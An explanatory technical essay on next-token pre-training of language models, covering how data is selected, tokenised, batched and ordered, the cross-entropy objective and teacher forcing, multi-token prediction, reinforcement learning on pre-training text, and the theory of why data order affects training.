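# Next-token pre-training and who controls the order of the training data

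## What pre-training is, and who decides what the model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, billions of numbers that start out more or less random. Pre-training is the first and longest stage in setting those numbers. Software runs the model over trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. After each portion, it adjusts the parameters so that the model would give a higher probability to the words that actually came next.

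The people who build the model collect the documents, decide how much of each kind to use and set the order, which is mostly random. The model has no part in these choices, whereas children and students can usually look away, ask a question or pick up another book.

### From a web page to an update

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, explains pre-training with the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Suppose that sentence appears on a web page about typefaces. The page would probably not make it into the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data and code along with the models. The institute's web collection began with 252.6 billion documents from a public archive, and 9.7 billion, or fewer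 than 4%, remained after filtering and the removal of duplicates.

If the page survives, a program called a tokeniser cuts its text into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and is the unit the model reads and predicts. "Jumps" may be one token or two ("jump" and "s"). The set of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed in advance. Patel uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and treats every word as one token, so the fox sentence is nine tokens long.

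The fox sentence's nine tokens are too few to process alone. For the first *OLMo* (2024) models, an earlier family from the same institute, the software joined all documents end to end, with a special token after each, and cut the result into sequences of 2,048 tokens. Olmo 3 uses sequences of 8,192 tokens. The fox sentence may therefore share a sequence with the end of a recipe and the start of a court ruling. Each update of the parameters uses a group of sequences called a batch. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, a batch holds 1,024 sequences, or about 8.4 million tokens.

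At each position, the model predicts the next token using only the earlier ones. After "The quick brown fox", it assigns a probability to each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The training software then looks up the probability of "jumps", the actual next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would get a penalty of about 10.4, and one that gave "jumps" a probability of one half would get 0.69. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these penalties. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) shows the loss falling sharply at first and then more slowly, to roughly 1.7 over 7.1 trillion tokens. In natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the token that actually came next.

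In the last step, the update, the software works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss on this batch, then moves all the parameters slightly in those directions. A number called the learning rate scales these changes. Developers usually raise it from zero over the first few thousand updates and lower it towards the end. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the smaller model's learning rate finished at a tenth of its peak.

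The model then moves on to the next batch and doesn't train on the fox sentence again unless another page repeats it. The larger DeepSeek model trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens. Even if every batch had been that large, the run would have needed about 350,000 updates. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained on only 5.5 trillion tokens, but its batches were smaller, so it took about 656,000 updates.

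### Pre-training, mid-training, post-training

Most current models go through further stages after pre-training. Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more selective dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens of the best pre-training text together with maths and code problems, questions with answers, and instructions. Post-training then uses example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and tasks with a reward to turn the text predictor into a model that answers requests. Patel points out that training on example answers still uses the next-token loss from pre-training, but on a much smaller and better dataset.

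Developers draw the boundaries between training stages in different places. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token counts for two open models, treating everything between the first stage and post-training as mid-training. SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens of pre-training and 3.2 trillion of mid-training, while the smaller Olmo 3 model had 5.93 trillion and 150 billion. Mid-training was therefore 40% of the size of pre-training for SmolLM3 and 2.5% for Olmo 3, and post-training was less than 1% for both.

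A change of stage is also a decision about order, since someone chose to put the selected text last. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the generation of models before Olmo 3, describes its two stages of base training as following recent work on curriculum learning. A run can therefore have a curriculum even if it shuffles its data thoroughly within each stage.

### Four ways to arrange what comes next

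Someone who learns Spanish words from a shuffled pack of cards gets them in random order, regardless of how hard each word is or what she already knows. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) describes presenting training examples in random order as the traditional practice in machine learning, and it is still the usual practice within a stage of pre-training.

Even a random reading order can be fixed before training starts. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes how this worked in the second training stage of an OLMo 2 model. The software numbered about 12.57 million chunks of text and shuffled the numbers once, before the first update, using a seed of 42. A seed is a number that makes a random-number generator repeatable. Each update then used the next 512 chunks on the shuffled list. The run stopped with about 3% of the chunks unread, and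 only the seed determined which ones.

A curriculum is a deliberate, non-random order, or a planned change in the mixture of data. In its simplest form, a teacher fixes it beforehand, as when schools teach arithmetic before functions and functions before calculus, regardless of who is in the class. The original definition in machine learning, which Wang and colleagues trace to Bengio and co-workers, follows this model closely. Training begins with easy examples, gradually adds harder ones, and ends with the full data. Later writers dropped the requirement to go from easy to hard and count any sequence of changing weights on the data as a curriculum. This wider definition suits language models better, because their developers often plan around quality or subject matter. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a curriculum over about 19.7 trillion tokens that moves from broad, noisy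 text to highly curated text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a schedule that begins with 19 datasets, ends with 57, and shifts their weights at every step.

A private tutor, unlike a school timetable, can look at a pupil's mistakes from last week and choose this week's exercises to match. The pupil's results now affect which exercises come next, but the tutor still chooses them. Wang and colleagues review software in which a second program acts as the tutor. One such program gives more practice on the task where the learner's score is changing fastest, up or down, on the reasoning that a steep rise means progress and a steep fall means forgetting.

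In active learning, the learner's own choices determine which data or answers it gets next. A person who reads a novel in a foreign language and looks up only the words that keep her from following the story is learning actively. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) mentions the machine counterpart, in which a measure of the model's uncertainty helps select the most informative examples.

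It is harder to tell a tutor from a self-directed learner in software than among people. In self-paced learning, each round of training uses only the examples on which the model's current loss is below a threshold, and the threshold rises until all the examples are included. The term comes from education, where, as Wang and colleagues note, it means that students control what, how, when and for how long they study. The model has much less control, because although its loss sorts the examples, an engineer wrote the rule and usually decides how fast the threshold rises.

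It seems better to treat learner control as the degree to which the learner's own state or choices determine its next training data. Shuffled pre-training gives the learner practically none, a tutor who responds to results gives it some, and active learning gives it more. Even a learner with the most control follows some rule it did not choose. Dupoux and colleagues want much more learner control in AI and complain that current systems have "outsourced" learning to human experts. Yet they propose to hardwire the component that would decide when to observe, explore or act, as evolution did for animals. They offer an argument and a proposed design, which they say needs substantial further work.

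### Who makes the decisions in a run

In ordinary pre-training, the developers nearly always decide what the model reads, sometimes through a procedure they have set up. For example, their choice of mixture determines how often a text appears in training as well as what it is about. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, with about 2.3 passes on average through its code but only 0.7 passes through its multilingual web text.

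Ettinger and colleagues used many small models, each with 30 million parameters, to help choose their data mixture. They trained each model on 3 billion tokens mixed in different proportions, scored it, and fitted equations to predict which proportions would work best. The mixture therefore depended partly on the results of these small models, but not on those of the model later trained on it.

Developers also decide when to stop training, and they sometimes stop earlier than planned. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage that was scheduled for about 8 trillion tokens but ended after 6.4 trillion.

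| Decision | Who normally makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which documents | Developers, through filters and classifiers | Ettinger and colleagues discarded the lowest-rated 40% of web text within each topic |
| What mixture | Developers, sometimes after trials on small models | *Beam Model Technical Report* gives about 35% each to English web text and code |
| What order | Developers between stages; a random-number generator within a stage | *OLMo* used the same shuffle for every run |
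| How large an update | Developers set the learning rate and batch size; the loss on the batch supplies the rest | *DeepSeek-V4* gives a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for the larger model |
| When to stop | Developers, by a token budget that they may cut short | *A.X K2 Technical Report* has a first stage that ended about a fifth early |

The model's state affects training in two ways, but it does not determine which batch comes next. First, it changes the effect of each update. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the loss, so the same batch has different effects early and late in training. Second, engineers monitor the model and can intervene. When the loss of the DeepSeek models suddenly jumped, the developers could return the run to an earlier state, although they found that the jumps still came back.

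### Two questions, and the evidence for them

The first question is whether training on the same text in a different order would produce a different model, and how different it would be. Developers already act as if the shuffle alone makes some difference. For the smallest model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, they ran the final stage three times with different random orders and averaged the three sets of parameters.

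A separate question is whether it matters that the learner does not set the order. A good teacher might find an order as useful as any the learner would have picked. A learner that chooses also tends to get different material, not just the same material in a different order. A fair test would record the sequence one learner chose, give the same sequence to another, and see whether the second did worse.

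Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Theory can show what follows from the objective and the update rule under stated assumptions, but it is a poor guide to how large an effect will be in a model with billions of parameters. Developers' reports do cover models of that size, but they seldom isolate the effect of order. Ettinger and colleagues put the time from the start of training to evaluation for one 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days and the cost at about $2.75 million, and few developers will pay that again just to change the order. When a staged run turns out well, the data, the learning rate and the order have usually changed together.

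Controlled experiments can train models on the same text in different orders. Researchers mostly run them on small models, and a benefit at that size may shrink or vanish in a large one. The evidence so far doesn't support broad claims either way. Wang and colleagues answered "yes, but not always" to the question of whether curricula help, and their evidence came largely from image recognition, translation and game-like tasks.

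Children have some control over what they take in from the beginning, since even newborns turn towards faces and voices. But researchers cannot reorder a child's experiences, so the evidence comes from observation and short experiments. Children also see and handle the things that people talk to them about, and they get replies. If a child learns more from a million words than a language model does, the child's ability to choose is only one of several possible reasons.

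## Theory of the objective: what predicting the next token rewards

A language model gives probabilities to single tokens, but its developers want it to handle whole texts. The chain rule of probability connects the two. The probability of a text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

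P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The equation is exact and holds for any kind of text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, therefore grant that for any distribution of texts, some next-token predictor could reproduce it. Most of the dispute about the objective is over whether training finds that predictor.

### From a product to a loss

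Suppose a model has read "The quick brown fox" and gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5. It then gives "over" a probability of 0.25 and "the" a probability of 0.8. The probability of the three tokens together is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. Over a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the product would usually be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. Using logarithms avoids this problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It also leaves the ranking of models unchanged, since a higher probability always has a higher logarithm.

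The negative logarithms of the three probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their mean is the cross-entropy loss, 0.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as it would be between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

Statisticians call this procedure maximum likelihood estimation, which means searching for the parameters that make the observed text most probable. Those parameters also minimize the cross-entropy loss, because that loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens. For fixed parameters, the loss on a collection of documents does not depend on their order.

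### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026) imagine a model trained on two sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat". After "The zookeeper fed the", the best prediction gives each animal a probability of one half. Its loss is 0.69 nats whichever animal follows. This loss, called entropy, arises because the text can continue either way at this point.

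A worse model might give "panda" 0.9 and "lion" 0.1. It would lose only 0.11 nats on the first sentence but 2.30 on the second, or 1.20 on average. The extra 0.51 nats are the divergence between the text and the model (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The same split holds for any text and any model:

cross-entropy = entropy of the text + divergence between text and model

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text. The entropy doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so training can reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence. The objective therefore rewards matching the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten web pages repeat a mistake in some context, a model minimizes its loss there by giving the mistake a probability of 0.9.

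The entropy here is a property of the process that produces the text. A model that trains on the same few pages many times can memorise them and push its training loss below the entropy, but this won't help it predict new pages. Nobody can measure the entropy of web text directly, so we can't tell from a reported loss, such as the Instella model's 1.7 nats, how much of that loss further training could remove.

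### How much each token teaches

The last layer of a model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss on one token is therefore the logarithm of that sum, minus the score of the token that came next. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's predicted probability minus one if that token came next, and the predicted probability otherwise.

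The model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.5, so the gradient for its score is −0.5, and the gradients for the other tokens' scores add up to +0.5. The update moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of "jumps" and lowers the rest. The gradient is −0.75 for "over" and only −0.2 for "the". At a probability of 0.99 it would be −0.01, so a batch has less effect once the model predicts its tokens well.

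A large gradient can still be useless. A model that has learned the zookeeper sentences perfectly still gets a push of one half towards "panda" when it trains on the first and an equal push towards "lion" when it trains on the second. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) separates the gradient into the model's real error, which shrinks with training, and a sampling noise that averages zero but never goes away. This matters for any scheme that uses a model's uncertainty to select its data, because a rule that picked the texts with the highest loss would pick a lot of random text, such as lottery numbers.

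### Teacher forcing

During training, the model always predicts from the real preceding text. If its best guess after "The quick brown" is "bear", the next prediction still starts from "The quick brown fox". Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the finished model writes, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

Teacher forcing also makes training on trillions of tokens practical. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) describes how the model receives the entire sequence at once, while a mask stops each position from drawing on later tokens. Because the correct earlier tokens are already there, the model can make all its predictions in parallel. One pass over a sequence of 8,192 tokens yields a loss at practically every position. A model that trained on its own output would have to generate those tokens one after another.

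Next-token training creates a mismatch between training and use, known as exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model never learns to recover from its own errors because, during training, the input returns to the correct text after every mistake. In a common calculation, a 1% chance of error at each token gives a more than 86% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't think this calculation shows much about how serious the problem is, because it assumes that the model has learned to predict each token accurately. A program that checks the output and backtracks could then repair many of the errors.

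Fahes and colleagues tested a partial remedy in fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training. They gave the model inputs that blended each correct token with the model's own predictions for that position. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained this way scored 49.3% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 44.7% with ordinary teacher forcing and 46.4% with an older method that replaces some correct tokens with the model's own. Results got worse when the researchers fed the model's predictions back through it more than a few times. Some exposure to its own predictions seems to help a model, at least on mathematics. The problems and reference answers still came from a fixed dataset.

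### A simple task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan's main criticism is that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token in the first place. They illustrate this with a puzzle about a graph that has a centre and several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model reads a shuffled list of the links, then the number of the centre and the number at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. In an example from *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), the centre is 4 and the arms run 4-8-2-7, 4-9-1-3 and 4-5-10-6. If the goal is 7, the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The path is easiest to find by starting at 7 and working backwards, since only one link leads into each point.

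Teacher forcing makes most of the answer even easier to fit. With the correct 8 in its input, the model can predict 2 by looking up the link that starts with 8, then 7 by looking up the link that starts with 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan name this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The shortcut doesn't work for the first step out of the centre, because 8, 9 and 5 all follow 4. But once the model has learned the shortcut, the later tokens no longer train it to work backwards. The first step alone provides a very poor training signal, because a method that gets all but one of its stages right will still usually produce the wrong number.

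A small Transformer, the larger pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a quite different architecture, all fitted a training set of 200,000 such graphs. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives an accuracy of about 50% with two arms and 20% with five.

The average loss can hide a failure of this kind because it counts every token equally, however much depends on it. In the three-armed example, a model that gave equal probability to each first step and predicted everything else perfectly would have a loss of 1.10 nats on one token and zero on the other three. Its mean loss would be 0.27, much lower than the 0.77 in the fox example, yet two in three of its paths would be wrong.

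### Is the objective at fault, or the data?

Two changes to the training showed that the models could solve the puzzle. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the answer written backwards, from goal to centre, even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also tried "teacherless" training, in which a meaningless token replaces the correct path in the input and the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit the training examples.

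Frydenlund repeated the original experiment with two million examples and, like Bachmann and Nagarajan, found that no runs succeeded. Asking for only the first step did not help either. The shortcut therefore does harm by removing the guidance that the later tokens would have given, not by interfering directly with the first step. Frydenlund then kept the links of each arm together and in order, and put the question before the graph. Every run then succeeded, still with teacher forcing, on graphs with two to five arms. Shuffling the individual links again brought the success rate back to zero. The way the text presented the graph was evidently part of the problem. The architecture alone does not explain the failure, since a version that could read the graph in both directions also failed on the shuffled links.

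*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) kept the same graph but changed the answer in some training examples, inserting a later stretch of the path, between special markers, before the first step. The architecture, teacher forcing and cross-entropy loss stayed the same. On graphs with 2, 5 and 20 short arms, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% respectively to 100%. With two longer arms, it stayed near 50% in ordinary generation but rose to 91% when the model first generated a stretch of the path that it selected itself.

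The amount of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes the weak scores of two rival training methods to its use of a fixed set of 200,000 graphs. Earlier experiments had generated new graphs for every batch.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bachmann and Nagarajan used writing the path backwards as evidence against teacher forcing, but this also changes the layout of the data. The failure seems to need both teacher forcing and a text that states a decision before the things that determine it. Plenty of human writing has that form, but human writing also includes outlines, drafts and worked solutions that put the decision after what determines it. A result on one puzzle can't show which matters more over trillions of tokens.

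### Tasks where no rearrangement helps

In a follow-up, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce new examples of a hidden pattern, using tasks that are harder to fix by reordering the text. In one task, each training example names two children and then their parent, all from a family graph that the model never sees whole. The natural way to make up a new example is to choose the parent first, but the parent is last in the text. In another, the model must produce three points that are all linked to each other. In the remaining two, it writes a shuffled list of links that could be rearranged into a circle or a line. Only the family task has a natural order in which to write the tokens.

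The score was the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, adding teacherless training to the usual objective raised the score on all four tasks and nearly quintupled it on the family and triangle tasks. The comparison favoured next-token training, if anything, because Nagarajan and colleagues chose the learning rate to suit it. The next-token models failed mostly by reproducing training examples. For a Transformer with 86 million parameters, teacherless training helped much less or not at all. A diffusion model of similar size, which starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, scored up to five times as high as next-token training.

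Nagarajan and colleagues explain the gap by how much data each method needs. A model that plans the parent first only has to learn which children belong to which parent. A next-token model can infer the parent from the two children that precede it, so it learns to predict the second child from the first, which requires seeing pairs of siblings. If every parent has 50 children, this takes roughly 50 times as many examples. They therefore describe the problem as inefficient use of data, whereas the path puzzle was closer to impossible, and they expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows.

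They also list many limits, including that the models were fine-tuned on tiny artificial tasks, where success does not guarantee success on harder ones. A first trial on real text gave only weak support for a claim about creativity in general. Larger models with the teacherless objective wrote slightly more varied summaries of the same quality for one collection of news articles, but the difference was not always noticeable for another.

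*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that language models trained only to predict the next token contain a large amount of information about later ones. In *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026), Goel, Gagrani and colleagues got usable predictions of several future tokens from such models without retraining them. Next-token training can produce this information because later predictions draw on the model's internal states at earlier positions, so the loss on a later token also adjusts what the model computes earlier. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) takes similar findings as a sign that the problem may lie in generating text one token at a time rather than in the Transformer itself.

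### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict tokens beyond the next one. After "The quick brown", the model has to predict "fox" and also, without seeing "fox", the token after it. Extra output components called heads make these further predictions, and their losses are added to the usual next-token loss. Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use the method. The extra heads can also speed up generation by drafting several tokens that the model then checks in a single pass.

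There is also a theoretical case for multi-token training. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) argues, with proofs, that it finds a circuit for reasoning backwards that next-token training cannot. However, results on the path puzzle are mixed. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token models with four heads failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved them all.

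Separate predictions can also combine into a wrong result even when each is correct. After "The zookeeper fed the", one head may correctly give "panda" and "lion" a probability of one half each, and the next head may correctly do the same for "bamboo" and "meat". If the software draws both words independently, it pairs the panda with meat or the lion with bamboo half the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues address this after pre-training by using a copy of the original model to evaluate the tokens that the multi-token model generates. Their models generated text more than three times as fast and lost less than 5% in accuracy on school mathematics.

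The effect of multi-token prediction on quality depends on model size and subject. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), models with 7 billion parameters gained nothing on multiple-choice tests from predicting two tokens and did slightly worse when predicting four, though both versions wrote better summaries. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2025), in *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models*, found that models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters got worse at predicting ordinary text when trained to predict four tokens at once. Starting with four and dropping to one in stages recovered some of the lost performance but did not beat plain next-token training. This curriculum changes the objective, not the data, and the researchers fixed its schedule beforehand.

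Teoh traces some of the damage to the sampling noise described above. The extra heads normally learn from the token that appeared in the text, which includes that noise. In the "soft" version, they pass back to the rest of the model only the difference between their predictions and the model's own next-token prediction for the same position. Teoh compared the objectives by training models on about 31.5 billion tokens. The results at the largest size, 1.2 billion parameters, were as follows.

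| Objective | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | Mean accuracy on eight tests | Coding problems solved within 64 attempts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 10.57 | 56.75% | 39.02% |
| Standard multi-token | 10.89 | 56.80% | 40.85% |
| Soft multi-token | 10.74 | 57.31% | 43.90% |

Both multi-token versions were slightly worse than next-token training at predicting the next token on web text, but better at writing code. At 167 million parameters, both also had lower mean accuracy. The gains on the eight tests are small, and the largest of these models is far smaller than the commercial models that use the method.

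Multi-token prediction draws more targets from each passage without changing the passages or their order, so the model still has no choice of data. In the soft version, the model's own predictions serve as targets for its extra heads, so its state has more influence on what it learns from a passage but still doesn't affect which passage comes next.

### Reinforcement learning on pre-training text

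In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a rule assigns that output a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Developers mostly use it after pre-training, but several groups have applied it to ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it predicts each token, and receives a reward only if the prediction matches the text. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict the next segment of text instead.

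*RLP* (2025) uses a finer reward, the amount by which reasoning raises the log-probability of the actual next token compared with a prediction made without reasoning. If reasoning raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is 0.69 nats. This reward is closely related to cross-entropy, and *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) even treats cross-entropy as a special case of a reward, though under teacher forcing the tokens come from the corpus rather than the model.

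With these methods, the model writes the reasoning it is trained on. The corpus still supplies the passage and the correct continuation, and the model does not choose the passage. The model has more influence over its training material in most reinforcement learning after pre-training, where it writes whole answers.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show how this can shift the mixture of data. They trained models to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training answers were long and gave the running result after every bit, while others gave only the final result, which is very hard to learn to predict directly. With 50 bits and a quarter of the answers long, the model's most probable answer was still no better than chance after next-token training on about 10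 million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many examples. With 11 or 12 bits, next-token training eventually succeeded by itself, so the obstacle was a shortage of examples, not the model's capacity.

The simplest version of the method trains the model on its own correct answers. At the start, a quarter of its answers are long, and nearly all of these are right. The rest are short, and half of them are right by luck. So 40% of the correct answers are long, and after a second round the share would be 57%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the model's most probable answer became the long, correct one once long answers made up about a third of the data. Training on its own correct answers had changed the mixture of the model's training data, although the researchers still supplied the bit strings and the rule for a correct answer.

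## Theory of data order: why sequence matters when the objective ignores it

Reordering documents doesn't change a fixed model's average loss on them. But training updates the model's parameters after every batch, so the effect of each batch depends on the batches before it. Training on the same text in two different orders may therefore produce different models.

The order of training examples can change the result of training even when the objective ignores that order. This happens even with one parameter and two examples. Each example has a target number, the penalty is the squared distance between the parameter and the target, and each update moves the parameter halfway to the target. The parameter starts at 0. If the targets are 0 and then 1, the first update changes nothing and the second moves the parameter to 0.5. If they are 1 and then 0, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 0.25.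 The objective is the average penalty over the two targets, which is calculated the same way in either order, but it is 0.25 for the first result and 0.3125 for the second.

The final value is a quarter of the starting value, plus a quarter of the first target, plus half of the second. Smaller steps narrow the gap between the two orders. A parameter that moves a tenth of the way each time ends at 0.1 in one order and 0.09 in the other. More passes don't close the gap. With steps of a half, repeating "0, 1" brings the parameter to two thirds at the end of each pass, and repeating "1, 0" brings it to one third, while the best value is 0.5. If both targets were 1, the order would make no difference.

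### What shuffling does

Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose. If all the code came first, every update in the first half of training would be based on code alone, and training on the prose would then undo some of what the model had learned. Shuffling gives each batch roughly the same mix as the whole corpus. A batch of 1,024 sequences, the size used for the larger Olmo 3 model, then contains about 512 sequences of code, and in roughly 95% of batches the number is between 480 and 544.

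The gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients, so the gradient of a randomly chosen batch equals the gradient of the whole corpus on average. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training rule, multiplies the batch's gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Its updates therefore point on average in the direction that lowers the corpus loss fastest, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to find that direction exactly. In *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write each update as the full gradient plus a random error that averages zero. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the error.

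In the one-parameter example, choosing 0 or 1 at random each time moves the parameter on average to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, halving the remaining distance to 0.5 at each step. Any single run still fluctuates. With steps of a half, the parameter is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 after long training. With steps of a hundredth, it is typically within about 0.035 of 0.5. Shuffling removes the systematic bias towards one kind of text, but reducing the randomness requires small steps or large batches.

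Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, use a standard bound to show the trade-off. For SGD with a constant learning rate η on a bowl-shaped loss, the expected gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss after t updates is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ × (squared distance from the starting point to the best parameters) + ησ²

Here μ measures the curvature of the loss and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the gradient error. The first term shrinks exponentially with training, and faster if the learning rate is high. The second shrinks only if the learning rate does. This is a reason to start with a high rate and finish with a low one, although the bound assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have.

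The case for shuffling rests on several assumptions. Every sequence must have the same chance of entering the next batch, whatever the model's current state. An active learner that picks texts by its own uncertainty breaks this condition, so its updates no longer point on average towards the best parameters for the corpus unless the software reweights them. The data mixture must also stay the same, because a new training stage with a different mixture changes the average that the batches represent. Finally, the update must be proportional to the gradient, but AdamW, for years the standard training rule for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a measure of its recent size, so its average update follows the corpus gradient only roughly.

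Going once through a shuffled list is slightly different from drawing at random. After the target 1, only 0 is left, so the second update isn't a fair sample of the pair. A corpus of trillions of tokens is more naturally treated as a sample from a much larger body of text. Each batch in a single pass is then a fresh sample of that larger body, and its gradient points on average towards lower loss on new text, which is what developers want. This no longer holds with repeated passes, because the model has already adapted to the text in each batch.

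In a single pass, each passage gets only one position, so a passage in the five-hundredth batch doesn't appear again. Over several passes with a new shuffle each time, a passage might come early in one and late in the next, and the advantages would tend to even out. With only one pass, some passages end up in worse positions, even though the shuffle gave them all the same chance of a good one.

### When order would make no difference

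*The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hypothetical case in which order makes no difference. A student has two textbooks that never contradict each other, enough memory for both, and enough time to study until further study changes nothing. The student ends up knowing the same things whichever book comes first.

They then formalize this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Training on a subject moves the parameters only in the directions that its examples cover. If two subjects cover separate directions, or if one covers all the directions of the other, both orders lead to the same parameters. If the directions partly overlap, the orders lead to different parameters, but the effect on performance shrinks as the examples cover more of the possible directions.

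Pre-training meets none of the three conditions in full. A single pass over the text ends long before the model stops changing, web pages contradict one another, and a model can't store everything it reads. When training is short, the theory also predicts that the effect of order depends on the length of training. In an approximation for small steps, the part of the effect that depends on order grows with the square of the number of updates, while the rest grows in proportion to that number. The balance between the two parts can therefore reverse, as it did for 72% of random pairs in simulations, so an arrangement that looks better after 1,000 updates may look worse after 10,000.

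Chen and colleagues tested these ideas in 761 fine-tuning runs on competition mathematics, using 12 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points of accuracy. They repeated that comparison twice and found a difference of 1.0 point in the same direction the first time and 1.5 points in the opposite direction the second. For two of the six pairs of skills, the better order changed between runs. Doubling the data reliably added about 4.6 points.

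Order had a much clearer effect when the data contained contradictions. The researchers split one set of problems at random and wrote the answers for the two halves in incompatible but equally correct forms. Presenting the halves one after the other instead of mixed together hardly changed accuracy, but it shifted the share of answers in one of the forms by about 27 percentage points for one collection of problems and 44 for another. When both halves used the same form, the shift was half a point. As in the one-parameter example, the two targets can't both be met, and the one that comes last has an advantage. The effect disappeared when the input stated which form to use. All of these runs started from models that had already been through pre-training, so they can't show how large such effects are in pre-training itself.

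### How much weight each update keeps

AdamW does two things at each step. It multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one, which is called weight decay, and then adds a new update based on recent gradients. If the learning rate is η and the strength of the weight decay is λ, the first part multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ. *Straight to Zero* uses this to describe the final parameters as a weighted average of all the updates, after dividing each one by λ to put it on the right scale. In a run of T steps, the weight of update i is

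cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor reflects how strongly update i entered the parameters, and the others reflect how much of it the later steps left in place. The weights and the share that remains from the starting values add up to one. In the one-parameter example, ηλ would be one half, so the last target has a weight of one half and the one before it a quarter.

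Suppose ηλ stays at 0.001 for 4,000 steps. The last update has a weight of 0.001. The first update's weight shrinks by 0.1% at each of the 3,999 later steps, to 0.001 × 0.999³⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.000018. The last update weighs about 55 times as much as the first, and the last thousand updates have 63% of the total weight. If a model with this schedule were trained on text in date order, the most recent years would have much more weight than the earliest.

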